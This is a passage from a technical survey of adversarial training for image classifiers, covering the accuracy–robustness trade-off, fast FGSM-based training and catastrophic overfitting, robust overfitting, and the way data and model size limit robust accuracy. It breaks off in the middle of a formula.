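All three methods lose clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the loss grows with the radius. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), a network trained in the ordinary way reached 92.20% clean accuracy. PGD training at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 lowered this to 89.64%, 86.54% and 79.57%. At 8/255, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images recovered 5.2 points of clean accuracy but reduced accuracy under attack by 4.4 points.

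Tsipras and colleagues argue that such a loss may be unavoidable, and prove that it is unavoidable in one artificial problem. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x_1, equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is a random number with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each of these further features is almost useless alone, but their average has mean 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier can therefore ignore x_1 and predict y from the sign of this average with more than 99% accuracy.

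An attacker with radius 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by −0.06y. Their average then has mean −0.03y, so the nearly perfect classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. The attacker can't flip x_1, which is either +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only x_1 has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine the advantages of both. For any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, Tsipras and colleagues prove that

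robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. In 5% of clean cases, x_1 is wrong and contradicts the weak features. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can err on at most a fifth of these cases, so it can follow x_1 in at most a fifth of all such conflicts. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class, so the 95% of inputs with a correct x_1 all show the same conflict. The classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all inputs. More training data can't help, because the bound holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

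Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. The classifier that labels every stripe correctly has 0% clean error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% clean error and 50% robust error.

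### The reply: real classes are further apart

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in the artificial problem doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. With the numbers above, when an input has x_1 = +1 but its weak features average −0.03, the label −1 is over three million times as likely as +1 under the problem's own distribution. The attack has therefore moved the input to where the other label is almost certainly right. A radius that allows this violates the usual requirement that the true label stay the same throughout the ball.

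Yang and colleagues point out that classes of real images are further apart than the classes in these two examples. In the artificial problem the classes overlap, because a normal distribution gives some probability to every value, and in the striped example they touch. The closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are nearly seven times the radius of 8/255 apart. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the closest pair from different classes is 0.094 apart, or three times the radius, once three duplicate or very noisy images are removed.

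Their proof that a perfect and robust classifier exists for such data assumes that all classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier gives each class the score dist(x, class)/r and predicts the class with the lowest score. At an image of class y, the score of y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving by at most r changes each score by at most 1, so no other class can score lower than y.

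Tsipras and colleagues show that the conflict exists for some data, and that neither better training nor more data would remove it there. They don't show that CIFAR-10 is data of this kind. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they rule out an unavoidable conflict at 8/255 only for the images in the dataset, not for the distribution they were drawn from. Separation is also a weak condition, since any finite set of distinct images is separated at some radius, even if the labels are random.

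Current methods do not learn robust classifiers well from examples. Yang and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network resisted a ten-step attack on about 93% of training images but only 43.51% of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES at β = 6 from 48.58% to 52.32% without lowering clean accuracy. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that part of the loss in accuracy comes from the training methods, but dropout left the robust accuracy of PGD training almost unchanged.

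Tsipras and colleagues had allowed for this middle position, writing that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may get their high accuracy from fragile features and will lose accuracy when training removes those features. In 2026, *VanillaBench* compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and still found a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

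### What recent variants gain

Gonçalves and colleagues retrained all three methods under the same conditions and then added a small module, A3, that rescales the network's internal signals. During training, the module can dampen or amplify signals it treats as fragile, and an extra loss term penalises the network if the dampened version does worse than the amplified one. Only the dampened version makes predictions at test time. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

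| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| PGD training + A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |
| TRADES | 84.02% | 51.59% | 46.98% |
| TRADES + A3 | 83.77% | 55.10% | 49.27% |
| MART | 81.92% | 52.12% | 45.88% |
| MART + A3 | 82.69% | 59.05% | 47.29% |

Without the module, MART beats TRADES against PGD but loses to it under AutoAttack. Adding the module to PGD training raises accuracy by 9.5 points against PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Switching the module off after training lowered accuracy by 7.1 points under PGD and 0.6 under AutoAttack, which helps explain the difference. Most of the real gain therefore comes from the additional training losses, while the rescaling at test time mainly makes PGD less effective. On a larger network, the gains under AutoAttack were between 2.1 and 3.4 points.

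Other variants aim to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks methods by the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, and its basic method beats nine earlier ones on CIFAR-100. However, a network with no robustness can score higher on this average than one of those nine methods, which has 56.45% clean and 26.30% robust accuracy and so averages 41.38%. The ordinary reference network in *VanillaBench* has 92.12% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, so it would average 46.06% even with zero robust accuracy. In a further comparison, *Robust Alignment* uses the harmonic mean, which is zero whenever either accuracy is zero.

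### AI agents as designers of training methods

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks in which AI agents must invent better machine-learning methods. In one, the agent can rewrite the attack and the training loss of an l-infinity training procedure, but not the network, the data or the final test. It can see the code for PGD training, TRADES, MART and one other robust method, and can run at most three tests.

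On the eight tasks about trustworthy learning, the area that covers robust training, the best existing human methods scored an average of 45.6. The five agents scored between 26.2 and 39.4, and GPT-5.4 scored highest among them. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what newer systems can do.

For the l-infinity task, GPT-5.4 combined cross-entropy with a margin loss in the attack and gave more weight to images with a small margin or low confidence. The expert reviewers called its submission the most distinctive of the five. Qwen 3.6 Plus added a cross-entropy loss on attacked images to TRADES and gave both robust terms more weight on images where the network was less confident under attack. MART uses a similar weighting, based on confidence on clean images. Qwen's method came first among the five agents on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but last on handwritten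 digits, where the reviewers thought the weighting had made training unstable.

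## Cheaper training with single-step attacks, and why it can collapse

Replacing the ten PGD steps in each training update with a single FGSM step cuts the number of forward and backward passes from eleven pairs to two. The typical schedule described earlier then takes about 78,000 pairs instead of about 430,000. For years researchers thought this faster training was useless, because PGD attacks could fool networks trained on FGSM images.

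### "Free" adversarial training

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also removed the second pass. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also compute the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation. The method updates the weights to lower the loss and, at the same time, moves the perturbation by a full-radius sign step to raise it. The new perturbation is first used in the next pass, after the weights have changed slightly.

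One step per image would make a weak attack, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row and lets the perturbation build up. It cuts the number of epochs by the same factor to keep the total computation the same. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with m = 8, a wide network reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.33% under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, after 785 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training gave 87.25% and 45.53% but took 5,418 minutes. Clean accuracy fell from 91.45% with m = 2 to 83.94% with m = 10, since repeating batches more often means going through the dataset fewer times.

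### FGSM from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the free method worked mainly because its attack started away from the clean image. They added a random start to plain FGSM training. Their attack moves the image to a random point in the ball, takes one sign step from there, and clips the result to the ball. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8 levels, against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

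| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues called random-start FGSM training as effective as PGD training, though PGD is 4.6 points ahead in their table. At least on small networks for handwritten digits, an exact verifier confirmed that the robustness was real, certifying 96.8% of test digits at radius 0.1 after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

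Their best-known result is a network that reached 45% accuracy under PGD after six minutes of training, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original code of Mądry and colleagues on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from using half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which together cut PGD training to 17.5 minutes for the same accuracy. Switching to the single-step attack made training almost three times faster again.

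### Catastrophic overfitting

The two networks with zeros in the table have normal clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well for a while, then accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero, even on the training images. In the first row, stopping just before the drop preserved some robustness (38.86%) but left clean accuracy at 71.14%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone who monitored only FGSM accuracy would have thought the model had become much more robust. This collapse is different from robust overfitting, which is a slow loss of test robustness in long runs.

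In the same experiments, a random start raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Free adversarial training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger radii than plain FGSM.

### Why the full-radius step stops working

FGSM finds the worst point in the l-infinity ball if the gradient is the same everywhere in it. This is nearly true early in training. Later, the network can lower its training loss by making FGSM miss adversarial inputs that still exist.

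Suppose that the loss after a shift of d along the FGSM direction is

0.3 + 10,000 · d(0.03 − d),

and that the radius is 0.03. The slope at the clean image is positive, so FGSM jumps to d = 0.03, where the loss is back at 0.3 and the prediction is correct. Halfway there, at d = 0.015, the loss is 2.55. That leaves the true class a probability of about 0.08, too little to win among ten classes. PGD with steps of 0.005 gets to this point in three steps. Training on the FGSM image can't repair the error, because the loss it computes is 0.3. It has in effect become ordinary training, which also explains why clean accuracy tends to rise after a collapse.

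Measurements on real networks fit this picture. *SORA* varied the length of the FGSM step on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy stayed high for a step of 6 levels but dropped sharply for a step of 2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point in its ball, which is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch of the collapse.

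They also produced a collapse in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which greatly amplifies small pixel noise, and its weights had grown far larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

Another explanation is that a single-step attack may leave patterns in the image that reveal the true class, and the network can come to rely on them instead of the object. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens this to a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a chosen answer. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that infers the label from the full-radius perturbation will have a low loss at that point and possibly a high loss between it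 and the clean image.

### Straighter losses, more noise and shorter steps

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, acts on the curvature directly. It adds a penalty proportional to

1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ),

where η is a random point in the ball around zero and the gradients are with respect to the input. The penalty constrains the gradient's direction but not its size. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255. However, training now has to differentiate a gradient, which made it about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

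Remedies that need less computation depend on why a random start helps, and the explanations conflict. Wong and colleagues thought that training needs perturbations from the whole ball, whereas plain FGSM produces only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so perturbations from the whole ball weren't essential. They argued that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller on average, which keeps it where the loss is still nearly linear. In support of this, plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels instead of 8 and early stopping reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

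De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, avoided collapse while using larger perturbations. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to twice the radius, takes a full FGSM step from there and doesn't clip the result back to the ball. At a radius of 8 levels, the typical shift per colour value is about 12 levels, compared with about 7 for the random start of Wong and colleagues, so perturbation size alone cannot explain collapse. The loss surface stayed smooth in their plots, and they suggest that strong noise has a similar effect to GradAlign's penalty, with a third of the computation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached much the same method by simplifying GradAlign until only the noise was left.

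Noise is not a general cure. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, N-FGSM left 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, and *SORA* reached 35.54% with a step size that adapts to the curvature. If the slope along the attack direction falls from s to r·s over a step of length α, and keeps falling at that rate, it reaches zero at

α / (1 − r).

In the example above, the slope is 300 at the clean image and −300 after a step of 0.03, so r is −1 and the formula gives a step of 0.015, which reaches the peak exactly. In practice, *SORA* uses a fixed numerator and a running average of r from earlier batches. For each colour value, it draws a random step between zero and the result. The gradients come from computations that training does anyway. On CIFAR-10 the method used its maximum step almost throughout, so the adaptation matters mostly on harder data.

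Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, adapt the attack radius to each image. They doubled the radius for one part of each batch at a time and found that this triggered collapse when the model had low confidence in the images' true class, while images with high confidence tolerated the larger attack. Their method gives each image a radius between 4 and 12 levels and also adjusts the training labels. It scored 59.33% under 50-step PGD and 48.08% under AutoAttack, where two of the older single-step methods in the same comparison scored higher.

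### Collapse as a drift of the weights

All these remedies change the attack or the loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) looks at the weights instead. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and, every 100 batches, saved both the current weights w and their exponential moving average with decay 0.9995.

Between two consecutive saves, the current network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network stayed at 44–46% under PGD. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD. Since the loss hardly changes in this direction, its gradient barely pushes the weights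 back. The FGSM and PGD directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the drop, which gave a short warning.

Pan argues that the weights wander at random in such directions and that averaging cancels this out. The argument is informal, and the average of a plain random walk also drifts away over time. A simpler reason for the average's resilience is that it lags behind the current weights, since the latest 100 sets of weights make up only about 5% of it. In four of 11 earlier CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the average also collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later. In the other seven, it had not collapsed by the end of training.

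The proposed guard checks accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, it resets the weights to their average. It waits at least three epochs between resets and allows five in total. Healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points, while the first bad epoch of a collapse always dipped by at least 9.6. On one run, a threshold of 8 led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.94%.

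The guard does not work for plain FGSM training, which Pan used for the diagnosis, because the average eventually falls there too. This combination reached only 38.34%. Pan therefore combined the guard with a stronger single-step method that penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. Without the guard, this method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With it, four runs scored between 50.19% and 50.61%, averaging 50.45%.

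Only one of those four runs triggered a reset. The other random seed that had collapsed without the guard did not collapse this time, also without a reset, so something else prevented it, perhaps a different sequence of random numbers. Its earlier collapse had not shown up in the held-out PGD accuracy, and the guard could not have detected it. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%.

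### How close single-step training has come

Pan took the baselines from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), in which Pan and Yao trained about 20 methods with the same network, schedule and data. The table combines the two papers' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. NuAT and LIET are the strongest earlier single-step methods.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 1.93 |
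| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 1.95 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 0.55 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 0.53 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 0.55 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 0.54 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 1.56 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 0.72 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 0.82 |
| Pan's method with guard | 79.68% | 50.45% | 1.05 |

Plain FGSM does not fall to 0% here because Pan and Yao average the weights and keep the best checkpoint. They also average the weights for the other fast methods, so the fair comparison is with the second PGD row. Compared with the first row, even N-FGSM looks better than multi-step training.

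By that standard, single-step training has caught up on AutoAttack accuracy in this setting. Pan's method scores 0.04 points below PGD with averaged weights, well within the variation between runs, and takes a little over half as long, but its clean accuracy is 2.7 points lower. LIET's robust accuracy is half a point lower, and it takes 37% of the time.

On CIFAR-100, Pan's method scored 27.15% against 26.90% for PGD with averaged weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it scored 20.47% against 19.77%. The guard never triggered in the final runs on either dataset, so these results come from the underlying method. Both datasets required new penalty weights, because with the CIFAR-10 setting, accuracy under AutoAttack was 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet. The hours in the table don't include the search for better values.

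## How data, model size and compute limit robust accuracy

The networks in the last table were trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the best scored about 50% under AutoAttack. The highest RobustBench entry at the same radius scores 73.71%. It also uses TRADES with ten PGD steps, so the training method explains little of the difference. Its network is much larger and was trained mostly on computer-generated images, about 500 million in all, counting repeats.

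### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, a network can usually train until it fits every training image without losing test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this is not true of adversarial training. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a learning rate that drops after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, the network was 56.8% accurate on test images attacked with ten-step PGD. The loss on attacked training images kept falling after that, but accuracy on attacked test images had dropped to 48.6% by the end of training.

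They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

The simplest remedy for overfitting is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, tracked accuracy under attack on them and kept the best checkpoint. A ResNet-18 chosen this way was 53.1% accurate under attack, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Training to the end with weight penalties, blanked-out image patches or blended pairs of images gave worse results than early stopping. Larger networks also overfit, but their best checkpoints were more robust.

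Early stopping also changes how the methods compare. The 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%, while plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same attack. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains of newer methods. Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 networks for *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) and found a small advantage for TRADES. With early stopping for both methods and stronger attacks, TRADES scored 51.91% and PGD training scored 50.80%.

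### Perturbing and averaging the weights

Early stopping wastes much of the training run, because training ends before the network has learned to classify many of the attacked training images. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, looked for a way to train for longer. After 200 epochs, their ResNet-18 was 84% accurate on attacked training images and 43% on attacked test images, a gap of 41 points, compared with less than 10 in ordinary training. They moved the weights in random directions, attacked the images again after each move and recorded the loss. Moving the weights hardly changed the loss up to the best epoch but raised it steeply later in training, so the network had come to depend on very exact weights.

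Their method, adversarial weight perturbation, trains the network to tolerate small changes in its weights. Each update goes as follows.

1. Attack the batch of images with PGD, as usual.
2. Compute the gradient g of the average loss with respect to the weights w, and shift each layer's weights by v = γ‖w‖ · g/‖g‖, which raises the loss. With γ = 0.005, the shift is half a percent of the layer's size.
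3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights w + v.
4. Remove the shift and update the original weights with the gradient from step 3.

This takes about 8% more time. Under AutoAttack, it raised a wide network's accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% with PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES, while clean accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. The direction of the shift matters, since random shifts had almost no effect below 30% of a layer's size and did harm from about 60%.

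Weight averaging, which the single-step methods of the previous section also used, helps for a related reason. Gowal and colleagues found that it added 1.41 points on CIFAR-10 alone. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point mattered less. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) hypothesises that averaging works best alongside something else that reduces overfitting. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reported that altering the training images, which had failed in earlier work, improved robustness significantly when combined with weight averaging.

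### Why robustness takes more examples

All these remedies make better use of a fixed set of images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that the set may be too small. Their theory uses two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is yθ plus random noise of standard deviation σ in each of its d coordinates, where θ is a fixed vector of length √d that the learner doesn't know.

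Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ is 1. A learner who sees one example (x, y) can use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. Each weight is then 1 plus noise with standard deviation 5, but the noise mostly cancels when the classifier sums over the coordinates. On a new example, the score multiplied by the true label averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

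The noise in the weights does not cancel under attack, because an attack of radius ε lowers the score by ε Σ|w_i|, as in the linear case at the start. The absolute weights average about 4.07, so at ε = 0.5 the score drops by about 20,300 and nearly every prediction becomes wrong. If the learner averages yx over 25 examples, the noise in each weight shrinks from 5 to 1 and the absolute weights average 1.17. The attack then removes about 5,800 of the score's 10,000, and the classifier is nearly always right under attack.

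Schmidt and colleagues prove that this holds in general when σ is proportional to d^(1/4). One example is enough for 1% clean error, while 1% robust error takes a number of examples proportional to ε²√d. No learning algorithm can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50%. More data helps here because a robust classifier exists, whereas no amount of data could help in the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues.

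How many more examples robust accuracy requires depends on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1 needed only one. Pixels in images of handwritten digits also take nearly two values, which fits the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in their digit network. On CIFAR-10, the network that Schmidt and colleagues trained fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but was 47% accurate on attacked test images.

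### Unlabelled and generated images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that, in this same model, the additional examples need no labels. Training for stable predictions can be done without knowing the true class, as in the second term of TRADES. Their method, robust self-training, trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label the unlabelled ones, then runs TRADES on both sets together.

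"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" (Carmon et al., 2019) expanded the CIFAR-10 training set with 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and used a classifier to guess their labels. Accuracy under the paper's strongest PGD attack was 62.5%, against 55.4% for the earlier TRADES network, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same expanded set gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack, so the extra images alone do not make a network robust. On the house-number dataset SVHN, where 531,000 additional images have true labels, using those labels instead of guessed ones added at most one percentage point.

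The additional images must resemble the original ones. Gowal and colleagues ranked the images in Tiny Images by how confidently a classifier assigned them to a CIFAR-10 class, then added the highest-ranked ones to the training data. Accuracy under attack was 57.29% with the top 200,000 images and 59.12% with the top 500,000, but fell to 58.89% with the top million. Their final networks combined TRADES, averaged weights and a smoother activation function. With the additional data, the network with 36 million weights scored 62.80% under AutoAttack and the one with 267 million scored 65.88%.

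Later work replaced the collected pictures with generated ones. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used generative models trained only on the original training images and reached 66.10% robust accuracy. This gain is surprising because the generator was trained on no images that were unavailable to the classifier. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that generated images fill in the space between the originals more densely than cropping or blending does. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* also found some benefit from random samples that look like no real object, so realism isn't strictly necessary.

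Better image generators raised robust accuracy further. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. Bartoldson and colleagues, who used similar generators for their own network, give the 2023 paper's robust accuracy as 70.69%.

| Source of result | Additional training images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
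|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | none | 57.20% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 collected | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 500,000 collected | 65.88% |
| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | generated | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | generated by diffusion | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 500 million generated, with repeats | 73.71% |

The rows also differ in network size and training details, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of data. The two rows from Gowal and colleagues come closest because they share a network design, and they show a gain of 8.7 points.

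### A formula for the loss

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this progress could go. They looked for a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources behind it. Theirs has three inputs: the number of weights N, the number of training images D and the quality of the generated images. They measure quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match. With the fitted values, the formula is

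L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16.

L is the TRADES loss on the test images and their attacked versions. The network term shrinks as the network grows, and the data term shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term is the minimum loss, which neither a larger network nor a larger dataset can reduce. Lower-quality images raise this minimum and shrink the data term, so adding more of them reduces the loss by less.

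To fit the formula, they trained eight networks with 6 to 316 million weights on five datasets of 5 to 100 million images, showing each image essentially once. These 40 runs used their best generator, with an FID of 1.65, and determined every number except the two exponents on (1 + FID), which they fitted using runs with three other generators. They minimised the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, with a penalty that limits the influence of outliers. The fitted formula also predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit, but it worked poorly for their worst generator. They excluded small networks trained on very large datasets, which did worse than the formula implies.

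They convert loss to accuracy with a straight line they fitted to the same kind of runs: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. The table gives the results of both formulas for their record network, which has 366 million weights, and for some larger cases.

| Case | Network term | Data term | Floor | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record network, 500 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 0.561 | 73.6% |
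| Twice the weights and twice the images | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.561 | 75.2% |
| Unlimited weights and images, FID 1.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited weights and images, FID 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The close match with the formula's prediction is partly luck. The formula predicts accuracy under a PGD attack, which tends to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack, and the network was also trained on one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones.

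Training takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, or 1.4 × 10^21 for the record network. Doubling both N and D takes four times the computation and adds about 1.5 points of robust accuracy. Under the formula, N and D should grow at roughly the same rate, and by this standard Wang and colleagues used too large a network and too few images. With the same computation, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.59%, a point more than their network of 267 million weights.

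### The predicted plateau

The limit of about 90% in the last row of the table assumes unlimited computation and statistically perfect generated images. With generators as good as those of 2024, the same formula levels off near 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy would take about 10^30 operations even with perfect images, some 700 million times what the record network used. By their estimate, this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI processors of the time.

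The plateau is a long extrapolation. The formula gives a loss of 0.73 for the largest network and dataset in the fit, while its limit is 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a formula with a different data term to the same experiments. Its floor is 0.52, which the straight line converts to a robust accuracy of about 87%. Both formulas describe only one family of networks and one training recipe, so a better method could have a different floor. The evidence for slow gains from more computation is much stronger than the evidence for any exact ceiling.

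### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether some of the remaining errors were really errors. Under AutoAttack, their record-setting network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including the few it got wrong without an attack. Three people and GPT-4 sorted the attacked versions of these images into the ten classes and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The people then did the same for the unaltered versions.

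The three people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images, 25% less than for the unaltered ones. Assuming they would also classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. This is close to the formula's plateau, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as support for both figures.

They count an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one rater with high confidence, chose the original label, which makes 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown, as when an attacked image of a horse looks like a dog. The other invalid images show no clear object.

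The study's main weakness is that all three raters belonged to the research team. They knew the dataset, and the web page they used stated that the images were perturbed. Three raters are also too few to show how much people differ. Some of the errors behind the 90.46% estimate come from small, blurry originals and not from the attack, since the raters also got more than a tenth of the unaltered images wrong. However, the assumption that people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images makes the estimate too high.

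The standard test assumes that an image's true label stays the same throughout the perturbation ball. On this evidence, which is a rough count, the assumption fails for about 7% of test images at 8/255. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured don't rule this out, because an attacked image can look like a dog without being close to any particular photograph of one. If the original image showed a horse, a network with 100% robust accuracy would still have to label the attacked image a horse. Robust accuracy is therefore not a percentage of human performance, because a network could lose accuracy by giving the same label as people.

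Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test. On the remaining 9,273, their network scores 79.49% and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. This would be hard to make a fixed standard, because the 727 removed images come from attacks on one network, and attacks on another would alter the pictures differently. A similar problem arises in training, where the ten-step attack turned the same horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the network then had to learn as a horse.

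### Exponential misalignment

The network fails on the 1,902 valid images, which people mostly classify correctly. Salvatore and colleagues attribute such failures to the size of each class's perceptual manifold, which they define as all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample this region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability exceeds 0.9.

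They measure how many dimensions the samples fill with the participation ratio,

(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²,

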